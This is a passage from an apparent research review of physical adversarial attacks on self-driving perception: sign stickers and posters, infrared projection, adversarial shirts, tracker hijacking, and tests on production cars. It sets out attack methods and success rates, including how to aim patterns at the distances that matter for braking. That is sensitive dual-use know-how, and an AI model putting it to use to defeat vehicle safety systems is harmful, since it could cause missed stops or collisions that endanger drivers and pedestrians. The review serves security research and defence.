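Only the third pattern had a clear effect, and much of it depended on the background. In front of trees, Faster R-CNN detected the altered sign in 13 of 77 frames and the clean one in 71 of 77. Against the sky, it detected the altered sign in 65 of 132 frames and the clean one in 80 of 128. At close range against the sky, it detected the altered sign in 48 of 51 frames. Lu and colleagues suggested that poor contrast with the trees might explain the attack's success, and Chen and colleagues objected that even a person would have trouble seeing that sign. Small stickers computed by the same method occasionally fooled the detector, but only in edited images and when the sign was far away.

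Chen and colleagues' drive-by test is more convincing because it had a better control. They set up a real stop sign next to each altered one in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet (60 metres) at 5 to 15 mph, filming with a phone on the windscreen. They tested the bolder versions of three designs and counted any detection with a confidence of at least 0.30. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame, but recognised the altered signs as stop signs in one frame out of 1,217.

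The designs were less successful at producing a particular wrong label. The detector labelled the "person" sign as a person in 190 of 405 frames, and the "sports ball" sign as a ball in about 160 of 445. In most of the remaining frames it detected nothing there, which would still suit an attacker who wanted the car to miss the stop sign, but not one who wanted it to see a pedestrian.

### Posters and stickers against YOLO

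The sticker group next attacked YOLOv2, a later version of the detector that had recognised stop signs carrying their original stickers in 2017. Their first patterns failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the image, so they placed and rotated the sign at random in every round of optimisation. The loss was the highest stop-sign probability in any of the detector's boxes. Once the optimisation had lowered that probability in one box, the box with the next-highest became the target, so duplicate boxes could not keep the sign detected for long.

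They tested a full-size poster and two rectangular stickers, one near the top of a real sign and one near the bottom. Each video began 30 feet (9 metres) away and ended when the sign left the frame.

| Frames in which YOLOv2 missed the sign | Poster | Two stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
| Outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |

Both versions are visible, but the group designed them to resemble graffiti or odd lighting. The stickers did especially badly when the sign was partly outside the picture, because a sticker could leave the view while much of the sign remained. A poster covers the whole sign, so any visible part of the sign carries some of the pattern. Poor light, long distances and sharp angles could also reduce the sign to its shape, general colour and lettering, and the attack then failed. The researchers suggested that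 an attacker might have to change the sign's outline to overcome this.

The group also tried an appearing attack, placing stickers on a cupboard and an office wall to make YOLOv2 detect them as stop signs. From within 10 feet (3 metres), it did so in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The group had spent less time on this attack and simulated fewer conditions for it.

### Realistic streets and longer distances

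Zhao and colleagues wanted their patterns to work from up to 25 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They attacked Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, which finds small objects better than earlier versions of YOLO. The stickers covered 20% to 25% of the stop sign, and some were shaped like a butterfly or a company logo.

Zhao and colleagues' most useful finding was that realistic backgrounds made the attack more successful. Earlier attacks pasted signs into random pictures, but a detector learns what normally surrounds a stop sign. The team searched the web for street scenes and put the altered sign where a sign would plausibly stand. In outdoor tests with the camera facing the sign from 5 to 25 metres away, this raised the success rate from 31% to 53% against YOLOv3 and from 43% to 67% against Faster R-CNN. They also changed the loss so that the pattern disturbed the network's intermediate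 feature maps as well as its final scores, which added another 7 percentage points against YOLOv3.

The stickers were also less effective outdoors when the sign stood on a pole. They hid it from YOLOv3 in 53% of frames, compared with 76.6% without the pole. Indoors, they hid a sign on a pole in 92.4% of frames. A laboratory test of a loose sign can therefore greatly overstate how well the attack would work on a street.

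For an appearing attack, Zhao and colleagues targeted YOLOv3's grid for small objects, which uses the fewest pixels per object and is the easiest to fool. A poster 60 centimetres wide looks like a small object from far away, but only its centre is small enough from close up, so they optimised the whole poster for distant views and just the centre for near ones. On a cloudy day, YOLOv3 detected a stop sign in over 98% of frames between 5 and 10 metres at every angle tested. In sunshine, reflections made the poster much less effective beyond 15 metres.

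The hiding attack, by contrast, worked better from farther away. Across four angles, the stickers succeeded in an average of 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres, because YOLOv3 recognises a sign more easily when it appears larger. On real roads, at 6 and 30 km/h, the hiding attack succeeded in 60% to 75% of frames and the appearing attack in 63% to 81%. The hiding rates count every frame in which the detector missed the sign, including any in which it would have missed an unaltered one.

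### Blur, weather and night

Jia and colleagues added camera-shake blur and lower resolution to the simulated views. They attacked a version of YOLOv5 trained on Chinese road signs, and had their altered 40 km/h speed limit signs made to the material and size specifications of real ones. A penalty kept the altered sign close to the original, but they found stronger patterns were more visible.

They drove towards the signs from 30 metres away at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day. They counted a frame as a success for the hiding attack only if the network would have detected the unaltered sign there, a stricter rule than that of Zhao and colleagues.

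| Aim | Frames | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the sign | 824 | 96.5% |
| Make it read as any other sign | 525 | 90.5% |
| Make it read as a 60 km/h limit | 645 | 92.9% |
| Invent a 5 km/h limit | 630 | 60.5% |

Results varied more in separate tests under other conditions. On a cloudy day, the hiding rate fell to 50% at some combinations of distance and angle, and at night reflections lowered it to below 70% at others. The sign's height also made a large difference. At 25 to 30 metres, the network classified the altered sign as a 60 km/h limit in 3% of frames when the sign was 1.5 metres above the ground, and in 57% when it was 5.5 metres up.

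Studies of printed patterns disagree about whether it is easier to hide a sign or to make a detector report one that isn't there, though in principle the second should be easier. Jia and colleagues found hiding easier. They explained that a hiding pattern only has to destroy features, while an appearing pattern has to imitate those of a particular sign and keep them through printing and blur. In an outdoor test by Zhao and colleagues, an appearing poster facing the camera succeeded in 91.7% of frames, far more than their hiding stickers did. Distance helps hiding attacks and harms appearing ones, so the comparison depends on how far away the camera is.

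### Clothes and painted cars

A stop sign is easy to simulate because it is flat and rigid. Clothing and cars are harder, since clothing folds and a car's outline changes with the viewing angle. Lu and colleagues had already tried a curved surface in 2017, when they fitted three-dimensional models to videos of faces so that a pattern would follow the skin. Only strong patterns hid a face from a face detector in new views, and the researchers tested them only in edited images.

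Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, printed a pattern on a stiff board about 40 centimetres wide, which avoided the problem of folds. YOLOv2 could fail to detect a person who held the board in front of their body. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt!*, put a pattern on a shirt. They filmed a person walking in a chequered shirt to measure how the fabric bends, and added those deformations to the simulated views. The pattern hid the person from YOLOv2 in 57% of cases when worn, compared with 74% in edited images. Both patterns are brightly coloured and obvious to anyone nearby. They are also designed for people who want to avoid detection, which makes sense in front of a surveillance camera but not in front of a moving car. On the road, the people at risk would be those who wore such a shirt without knowing what it did.

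A pattern on a vehicle must work from all sides, and attackers usually generate the views with a graphics program. Many such programs provide no gradient from the image back to the paint. *CAMOU* (Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues, 2019) therefore trained a second network to predict how well a detector would recognise a car with a given paint pattern, and optimised the pattern on that network. *FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used a renderer that does provide gradients and covered the entire body of the car. *CAMOU* was tested only in simulation, and the physical test of *FCA* used a toy car. Zhao and colleagues also applied their hiding method to a car, but released the results only as demonstration videos. There is therefore much less evidence for full-size painted cars than for signs. Such a pattern would also be far more conspicuous than a sticker, although passers-by might take it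 for an unusual paint job.

### Infrared light and the edges of signs

Two attacks from 2025 are designed to avoid visible patterns. In one, described in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) shone an infrared torch at a sign through a transparent film printed with small squares. People cannot see near-infrared light, but many camera sensors detect it. The light shifts the sign's colours in the image, mainly towards red, except where the squares block it. The equipment cost less than 50 dollars and fits into a box that an attacker could hide behind a bush 2 metres from the sign.

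The optimisation needs no gradient. It moves some of the squares at random, queries the network and keeps the new arrangement if the loss falls. For the physical tests, Zimmer and colleagues averaged the loss over perspective changes of up to 35 degrees, brightness changes of up to 20%, motion blur and small errors in aiming the torch. They also simulated signs as small as 18 × 18 pixels.

Four of their five scenarios attack classifiers that receive a cropped sign, so they share the weakness of the 2017 sticker tests. The fifth is a hiding attack on a detector. As a car approached from 30 metres, the detector missed the sign in 79.8% of frames at 10 km/h and 85.7% at 30 km/h.

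The attack works only on a camera without an infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues argue that many car cameras lack one because it reduces vision in low light. Daylight also limits the attack. They tested it at about 1,000 lux, and their 12-watt torch produced a clear pattern up to about 1,100 lux. Open daylight usually exceeds 10,000 lux, so an attacker with this torch would have to wait for dusk or a very dull day. Headlights interfere less because European rules limit how much of their light may reach a sign.

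Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, confined their pattern to a thin ring around the edge of the sign, leaving the number or symbol uncovered. The ring occupies less than 10% of the image on average, and the loss includes terms that match its colour and texture to the sign. The ring scored well on the image-similarity formulas they used to judge visibility, but they did not ask people whether they noticed it.

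This attack also targets classifiers of cropped signs. Ji and colleagues printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, at angles of up to 15 degrees. The classifier used to compute the pattern misclassified 78.3% of the photographs, and three others misclassified between 43.3% and 51.7%. The attack succeeded less often as distance increased, even over this short range. The simulated views varied in size by only 10% in either direction, whereas a sign becomes six times as large in the image as a car approaches from 30 metres to 5 metres. The results show that a discreet border can mislead a classifier at close range, but they provide little evidence about a detector in a moving car.

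### Known and unknown detectors

Together, the tests on signs settle the question that the Illinois group raised in 2017. An attacker who knows a detector's weights can print a pattern that hides a sign in most frames of an approach, over tens of metres and in varied weather. Chen and colleagues' result is particularly hard to attribute to a weak detector, because the detector never missed the real sign next to the altered one. However, none of these drives exceeded 30 km/h, and the researchers recorded them with phones or small camera modules and analysed the frames separately.

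Success is much less certain for an attacker who doesn't know the detector. The table shows how often patterns computed on one detector worked against others outdoors.

| Source and aim | Computed on | Success against other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, poster that hides a stop sign | YOLOv2 | 40.2% (Faster R-CNN) |
| The same, stickers | YOLOv2 | 18.9% (Faster R-CNN) |
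| Zhao and colleagues, hiding | YOLOv3 | 9% to 46% (four detectors) |
| Zhao and colleagues, hiding | Faster R-CNN | 58% to 78% (four detectors) |
| Zhao and colleagues, appearing | YOLOv3 | 8.4% to 56.2% (four detectors) |
| Jia and colleagues, hiding | YOLOv5 | 71.0% to 97.6% (four detectors) |
| Jia and colleagues, 40 read as 60 km/h | YOLOv5 | 0% to 58.6% (four detectors) |

Some of the higher figures are partly due to how the attacks were tested. The Faster R-CNN that the sticker group used reports only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.80, so a sign detected at 0.75 counted as hidden. Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.30. The 46% and 78% in Zhao and colleagues' hiding tests come from SSD, which could not detect an unaltered stop sign beyond 15 metres, although the team shortened its videos to allow for this. Jia and colleagues trained all their detectors on the same collection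 of Chinese signs, which probably made the detectors' weaknesses more alike.

Transfer also depends on the individual pattern. Chen and colleagues tested seven other detectors on their indoor photographs and concluded that the designs mostly failed to transfer. Six of the seven found the stop sign in all 15 photographs of the design with no particular target label. With the "person" design, three of the seven missed the sign in at least 11 of the 15 photographs. These three included a small, fast detector that had found the sign every time with the other design, so distance alone cannot explain the misses.

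An attacker cannot tell in advance which of these cases a particular car resembles. A pattern that hides a sign from one public detector in 90% of frames might hide it from the car's network in most frames or in hardly any. An attempt to make the car read a chosen wrong speed limit would be even less likely to succeed. Computing the pattern on several detectors might improve the odds, but the attacker would need access to the car, or to one with the same software, to check whether it worked.

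## How tracking and braking distance decide whether missed frames matter

If a car's detector misses a stop sign in most frames, whether the car still stops depends on when its tracker drops the sign and how far ahead the car has to start braking.

### How a tracker creates and drops an object

Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, track objects with a Kalman filter. *Weighted Average Precision* (Li and Velipasalar, 2020) describes the filter as a repeated cycle of prediction and correction. The filter stores a position and velocity for each object and predicts where the object's box will be in the next frame. The tracker pairs new detections with these predictions, usually by how much the boxes overlap. The filter then updates the object's estimated position to a weighted average of the predicted and detected positions, giving more weight to the more certain one.

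Suppose the car ahead drifts to the right by 4 pixels per frame, and the filter predicts that it will be at column 304. If the detector puts it at 308 and both values get equal weight, the new estimate is 306, and the estimated sideways speed rises a little. If the detector misses the car, the filter keeps 304, predicts 308 for the next frame, and still sends the planner a position for the car.

The tracker creates an object only after the detector has found it in H consecutive frames, which filters out brief false alarms, and drops it after R consecutive frames without a match. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommended H of 0.2 seconds and R of 2 seconds, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. Working systems often use smaller values. Wang and colleagues list an H of 4 and an R of 6 for Apollo, 3 and 5 for Autoware, and 4 and 40 for a tracker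 from a research paper.

A detector that misses a sign in five frames, finds it in the next and misses it in five more has a miss rate of 91%. With Apollo's values, the tracker still never drops the sign, because the single detection resets its count of missed frames.

### Where on the road a miss counts

A car that brakes at a constant deceleration a from speed v needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

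A car travelling at 35 mph (15.6 m/s) and braking firmly at 6 m/s² has a braking distance of 15.6² / 12, or about 20 metres. The table also covers lower speeds and a gentler deceleration of 3.4 m/s², and shows how far the car travels during R missed frames at 20 frames a second.

| Speed | Braking distance at 6 m/s² | Braking distance at 3.4 m/s² | Travel in 6 frames | Travel in 40 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
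| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m | 3.4 m | 22 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m | 4.0 m | 27 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m | 4.7 m | 31 m |

If the car is travelling at 35 mph with firm brakes, the stop line is level with the sign and the tracker already follows the sign, an R of 6 means the pattern has to hide the sign in every frame between about 25 and 20 metres. If R is 40, the range is about 51 to 20 metres. Several of the older detectors can't find an unaltered sign from 51 metres, so the tracker might not be following it yet.

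The sign also has to stay lost for a moment. If the detector finds it again in the four frames after the braking point, the tracker restores it 3.1 metres later. The car then brakes too late and crosses the line at about 6 metres a second (14 mph).

Whether missed detections within the braking distance matter depends on how the planner treats a sign that vanishes. Wang and colleagues treat these misses as irrelevant because a car still at full speed can no longer stop in time. But a car that has already begun to brake is slower and needs less distance to stop. If its tracker drops the sign at 10 metres and its planner has not committed to the stop, the car could release the brakes. Some production cars instead remember the sign's position until they have passed it.

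### The chance of a long enough gap

If each frame is missed independently with the same probability, the chance of missing R frames in a row is that probability raised to the power R.

| Miss rate per frame | 6 given frames all missed | 40 given frames all missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | about one in a trillion |
| 90% | 53% | 1.5% |
| 98% | 89% | 45% |

Jia and colleagues used an R of 60 and argued that an attack on the detector alone would need a success rate of over 98%, since succeeding in 59 of 60 frames is not enough. This figure is not a reliable threshold, though later papers repeat it as a requirement. If misses are independent, a 98% rate produces 60 consecutive misses only 30% of the time. An attack with a much lower average rate could also succeed if it always works in the 60 frames that matter.

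The calculation also assumes that the tracker already follows the sign. The tracker starts following a sign only after H detections in a row, so a pattern that works from far away can prevent it from starting at all. If H is 4, the chance of detecting the sign in all four of a given set of frames is 6% at a miss rate of 50%, and one in 10,000 at 90%. An attacker with a strong pattern may therefore find it easier to prevent the tracker from following a sign than to make it stop.

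The weakest assumption is that misses are independent. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Suppose the overall miss rate is 50%, but nine out of ten misses are followed by another miss. The chance that six given frames are all misses is then 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 30%, which is about 19 times as high as for independent misses with the same overall rate.

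*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Collisions became rarer as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception system is safe, adds that the relation between single errors and sequences of errors can change with conditions such as rain or snow.

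Even a short gap in detection can cause a crash when the obstacle is close. In a worked safety case from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) removed the vehicle ahead from a simulated car's laser-scanner data at highway speed. Gaps of more than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking by an average of 0.6 seconds, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The vehicle had reappeared in the data before these collisions, but the controller treated it as a new object.

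### Five attacks and no violations

Wang and colleagues tested whether published stop-sign attacks could get past a tracker in time. They chose the most effective attack they knew of for each of four detectors: the sticker group's for YOLOv2, Zhao and colleagues' for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and the one from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* for YOLOv5, which they also ran against YOLOv3. They could not get code for any of the attacks, so they rebuilt two and printed Zhao and colleagues' images for the third. Their version of the sticker attack hid the sign in 61.0% of frames under the original outdoor conditions, close to the published 63.5%.

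In earlier tests, the vehicle often drove straight at the sign. Wang and colleagues instead put full-size prints at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from the driving lane, at distances from 45 down to 4 metres. They divided this range into nine bands and calculated each band's detection rate from at least 400 frames.

They then used these rates in SVL, a driving simulator. In each distance band, the software randomly discarded detections of the sign at the miss rate measured on the real road. The remaining detections went to a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. They tested each combination of attack and detector in ten drives at each of three speeds (25, 30 and 35 mph).

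No drive ended in a violation, even with the 71.2% miss rate against YOLOv2. The other miss rates were about 53% for YOLOv3 with either attack, 41.0% for YOLOv5 and 5.2% for Faster R-CNN. Most misses happened too far from the sign to matter. At 30 mph, for example, YOLOv3 still detected Zhao and colleagues' altered sign in 90.4% of frames in the last 5 metres before the braking point, more than enough to keep it in the tracker.

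The Faster R-CNN result is weak evidence about the attack itself, because Wang and colleagues used a differently trained version of the network and suggested that the pattern had transferred badly. Ten drives are also too few to rule out a moderate risk. If an attack caused violations on a quarter of drives, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none in ten.

### Patterns for the critical range

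Wang and colleagues traced the failures to how attackers choose the simulated sizes of the sign. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the car starts at distance D₀ and records η frames a second at constant speed v, the number of frames recorded by the time the sign reaches size s is

$$F(s) = \frac{\eta}{v}\left(D_0 - \frac{fL}{s}\right), \qquad \frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta f L}{v\,s^2}$$

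The number of frames the car records for each pixel a sign grows in the image is inversely proportional to the square of the sign's apparent size. With a focal length of 1,100 pixels, a sign 76 centimetres wide grows from 21 to 42 pixels as the car goes from 40 to 20 metres away, and at 35 mph the car records about 26 frames over that distance. Between 10 and 5 metres, the sign grows from 84 to 167 pixels, and the car records about 6 frames.

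Earlier attacks sampled the sign's size in the image uniformly from a range. If that range is 21 to 167 pixels, only 14% of the simulated signs are more than 20 metres away, whereas in a real approach the sign is that far away in 57% of frames. The optimisation therefore concentrates on signs that look large because they are close, and the car sees them at that size only after it should have begun to brake.

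The improved attack, SysAdv, samples sign sizes s with probability proportional to 1/s², using only sizes that correspond to a critical range of distances. This range runs from the braking distance to roughly the greatest distance at which the detector can still find an unaltered sign. In principle the far end also depends on the tracker's R, but an attacker may not know R, so Wang and colleagues used the detector's reach alone.

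A comparison in simulation supports the narrower range. With the sticker attack on YOLOv2, a pattern optimised for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide hid the sign in 81% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, compared with 1% for a pattern optimised for 30 to 416 pixels. The wide-range pattern did better between 4 and 5 metres, at 99% compared with 7%, but a car at these speeds can no longer stop in time from that distance.

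The next table shows how often YOLOv5 missed the printed signs on the real road.

| Distance | Unaltered sign | Original attack | SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20–25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25–30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |

At 35 mph, the six frames before the braking point lie between 20 and 25 metres from the sign. SysAdv raised the miss rate in that range from 11.8% to 93.4%, and the share of drives with a violation rose from 0% to 100%. YOLOv5 found the sign in about half of the frames between 15 and 20 metres, but by then it was too late for the car to brake in time.

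Across the six combinations of attack and speed that Wang and colleagues counted, the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. Changing only the distribution of sizes raised it to 20%, and changing only the range raised it to 28%. The rate rose much less at 25 mph, where the car does not need to start braking until 10 metres before the line. SysAdv hid the sign from YOLOv5 in only 4.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres. A smoother version of the pattern raised the violation rate at that speed to 10%. Lower speeds therefore protect the car both by shortening its braking distance and by moving the critical range to where the sign is large and hard to hide.

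Three other combinations are missing from the average because Wang and colleagues included only speeds at which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign. Their omission is hard to reconcile with the first set of results, which had no violations at any speed, with or without an attack. It makes sense for YOLOv2, which missed an unaltered sign in 69% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

### When the older patterns were enough

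The zero violation rate also depends on firm braking. Wang and colleagues repeated the YOLOv5 drives at 35 mph with a deceleration of 3.4 m/s². The original attack caused violations in 20% of drives with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. At that deceleration the car needs about 36 metres to stop, and YOLOv5 missed even the unaltered sign in three-quarters of frames between 35 and 40 metres. A detector that worked at longer range might have prevented many of these violations.

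Pedestrians were in more danger than the stop-sign results suggest. Wang and colleagues tested the pattern from *Adversarial T-shirt!* by adding it digitally to video from real roads. In the simulated drives, the original pattern led to collisions in 47% of runs on average, and their improvements raised this to 82%. Their collision table omits pedestrians without the pattern, so part of the 47% may come from a detector that misses pedestrians anyway.

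One pedestrian result shows why the rule for creating objects matters. At 35 mph, the original shirt led to collisions in 60% of drives with YOLOv5, although the network missed the pedestrian in only 37% of frames between 20 and 25 metres. Six misses in a row would be very unlikely at that rate. But the network also missed the pedestrian in at least 72% of the frames farther away, so the tracker had probably not yet created an object for the pedestrian. Apollo's H of 4 requires four detections in a row, and if misses are independent, the chance of that within the six frames between 20 and 25 metres is only about 27%.

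Calculations like this one match the simulation's results partly because Wang and colleagues discarded detections at random. Real misses would come in clusters, so an attack with a moderate miss rate might cause more long gaps in detection than the simulation produced. They ran only ten drives for each combination, assumed the attacker knew the detector's weights, and left tests on commercial systems such as Tesla's to future work. Their results are strong evidence that frame-level rates can mislead in either direction, but the exact violation rates apply only to one simulated car.

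### Moving an object instead of hiding it

Attacks can also target the tracker. Tracker hijacking, an attack by Jia and colleagues, erases the box around a car and creates a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches the new box to the car's existing track and gives that track a false sideways velocity. When the attack stops, the old track continues in the wrong direction for up to R frames. The real car is now too far from the predicted position to match the old track, so the tracker needs H detections before it creates a new one.

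The attacker can use this to make a parked car appear to move into the lane, or a car ahead appear to leave it. With the recommended settings, a phantom car cutting in could persist for 2 seconds and trigger an emergency stop. A real car would be missing for only 0.2 seconds after the attack, or 3 metres of travel at 35 mph, which would rarely cause a crash on its own unless the gap was already short. A large R makes it harder to hide an object from the system, but it also makes a phantom last longer.

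Jia and colleagues edited 20 driving clips, hand-picked from a random sample of 100. Hijacking needed two or three altered frames on average and almost always worked with three. An attack that only erased the box worked at most 25% of the time when it altered fewer than R frames. Those successes occurred because an object sometimes reappeared away from its predicted position.

The method was less reliable when another group repeated it. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates of 24.8% on three detectors and 8.3% on a fourth, all with Apollo's tracker. The paper explains that the original loss combines erasing one box with placing another, and that these objectives interfere, so either the real box stayed or both boxes vanished. Its own version adjusts the false box's position only while the false box is present and the real one is gone, and otherwise adjusts the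 confidence scores. This version succeeded in 98.1% of tests on edited video, across four detectors and four trackers.

Ma and colleagues fixed printed patches, 74 centimetres square, to the back of a car and filmed it inside and on the roof of a parking structure. Apollo's detector and tracker lost the car in 77.5% of the videos. In a digital comparison, patches succeeded 85% of the time at a calculated position and 20% at a random one.

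To estimate the effect on driving, the researchers fed the hijacked tracks into Apollo in a simulator at 20 and 40 km/h. Phantom cars caused an unnecessary emergency stop in 91.3% of runs, and displaced cars caused a collision in 71.3%. The printed patches meant to cause emergency stops succeeded only 80% of the time, so the simulated rate should not be read as the chance that a patch on a real street would cause one. Still, the attack does not need dozens of consecutive misses, which makes it a more serious challenge to trackers than a pattern that only hides an object.

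*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) describes how a person or vehicle can move so that the tracker swaps their identity with a nearby target's, which means an attacker might not need an adversarial pattern.

Other attacks overload the tracker with errors. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) altered every frame of simulated drives and lowered a combined score for detection and identity from 53–56% to 15–17% with YOLOv3. Four trackers all failed in much the same way. The attack worked by creating many small false boxes. When it used a single perturbation for all frames, most of these boxes were labelled "bird" with YOLOv3 and "chair" with YOLOv4. A driving system that follows only road users would discard many of them, so the drop in the score probably exaggerates the danger.

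Some newer trackers replace the Kalman filter with a network that carries its own description of each object from frame to frame. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) attacked these descriptions in one such tracker, MOTRv2, and lowered the same combined score from 59.6 to 29.6 on video of dense crowds. Neither study measured whether a car would brake or steer differently.

### Closed-loop tests in 2026

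In a closed-loop test, the attacked system drives, so each wrong output changes what the camera captures next. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested SysAdv on a real sign and in a closed-loop simulation. For the outdoor test, they filmed a printed pattern from a vehicle approaching it on a private road.

| Distance | Frames in which the pattern defeated YOLO |
|---|---|
| 20–12 m | almost none |
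| 12–8 m | 78% |
| 8–4 m | 100% |
| 4–1 m | 46% |

This is almost the reverse of the original SysAdv results, and the attack would not be much use against a car at 35 mph. The tracker would have about 10 frames to follow the sign between 20 and 12 metres, and the car should already be braking. Wu, Guo and colleagues explain that the camera could not capture enough of the pattern from farther away. Even an attack designed for the critical range can therefore fail there with a different camera and detector.

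Their simulated car used a simpler rule than a tracker. It began to stop once the detector had found the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. Without an attack, the car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the pattern on the sign, it missed more stops as its speed rose, and at 40 km/h it missed over half, even after the researchers matched the pattern's brightness more closely to its surroundings. With the printed pattern, the detector would have found the sign many times before the car came within 12 metres, so the simulated pattern probably worked from farther away.

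Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, ran closed-loop trials on an indoor track with the QCar 2, a small research car. Once the car had detected the stop sign reliably, they covered the sign with an adversarial patch for a set time. The car failed to stop correctly in 50% of trials when the patch was active for half a second, 90% after one second and 100% after three. The detector lost only seven or eight frames in half a second. In a separate series with random durations, the car stopped correctly in 5 of 30 trials, compared with all 30 without the patch.

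These trials confirm on a physical vehicle that the length of the gap decides the outcome, but they are weaker evidence about adversarial patterns. When the patch covered 30% or 60% of the sign, the detector's confidence fell, but it still found the sign often enough for the car to brake every time. The attack worked only when the patch covered at least 90% of the sign. A plain sheet of cardboard might have worked as well, but Tsai and colleagues do not report testing one.

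Without a tracker, a system has no buffer against bad frames. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) attacked a small robot car whose network converts each camera image directly into a steering target. Projected gradient descent, run on the car's own computer, pushed the steering well away from normal in ten trials. It also cut the frame rate by 68.5% because each perturbation took so long to compute. False lane lines from a projector caused a deviation about two-thirds as large, but they did not slow the car's computer or require access to its software.

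## What happened when production cars were tested

A production car gives researchers far less access than a simulator or a robot car. The manufacturer keeps its networks secret, and often the only visible output is an icon on the dashboard. Attacks on such a car are therefore usually transfer attacks, and testers can see that an attack failed but rarely why. Most of these tests target traffic sign recognition, the feature that shows the driver the speed limit or a stop sign ahead. In some cars, the recognised sign also affects the speed. Only a few tests have caused a car to manoeuvre wrongly rather than just display the wrong icon.

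### The first cars

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), engineers at the car-electronics supplier Harman International, reported in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* what they believed was the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. They used their own small classifiers to compute patterns for speed limit signs. They expected fewer than 5% of the patterns to work on a car, so they first displayed about 1,500 of them on a television and tested them with a camera and a different classifier. About 100 patterns fooled that classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it could read the unaltered sign. The team chose some of these by eye and printed them at full size.

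Morgulis and colleagues set up altered and clean signs around a test track in the Negev desert and drove an unnamed car past them at 30 to 70 km/h, reading the recognition result from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the system, and they did so on almost every lap. In some of these successes, the system froze for about a minute, which the team had not expected and could not explain. The team counted an attack as a failure when the system did not react to the sign at all, although a study of hiding attacks would have counted it as a success.

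The 40% figure applies to signs that had passed a strict selection, so it greatly overstates how often an arbitrary pattern would transfer. It better reflects what a patient attacker could achieve, but it comes from a single car.

In February 2020, the security company McAfee described tests on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, with cameras from the supplier Mobileye. Stickers on a 35 mph sign, computed using McAfee's own classifier, made a car display a limit of 85 mph. The researchers gradually simplified the alteration to a short strip of black tape, and the car still displayed 85. The tape changed the shape of a digit and was designed without a gradient, so the final test is more informative about how easily that camera misread a digit than about adversarial examples.

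In the McAfee test, however, the car wrongly began to accelerate towards 85 mph before the researchers braked. The cruise control on these Teslas could adopt the recognised limit as its set speed, but this seemed to work only when the driver switched it on with a double tap of the lever. A car already cruising at a chosen speed would presumably have kept to it.

McAfee informed both companies in autumn 2019. Neither announced plans to change the existing cars, but Mobileye said its newer cameras handled such cases. In what it called very limited testing, McAfee tried the attack on a 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera, and the camera did not misread the sign. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, so the original result applied to an ageing part of its fleet.

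Jia and colleagues tried two of their altered 40 km/h signs on an unnamed 2021 car, which displayed a speed limit only after it had passed the sign. The car displayed the limit for a normal sign but not for the altered ones. Wang, Xie and colleagues checked with the team and reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) that it had tried each attack only once. A recognition system may occasionally miss an ordinary sign too, so one missed sign per attack is weak evidence that the attacks work.

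### Four cars and thirty combinations

Wang and colleagues, most of whom had also developed SysAdv, tested whether such successes extend beyond one car. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but the team agreed with the manufacturers not to say which, and calls them C1 to C4. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both.

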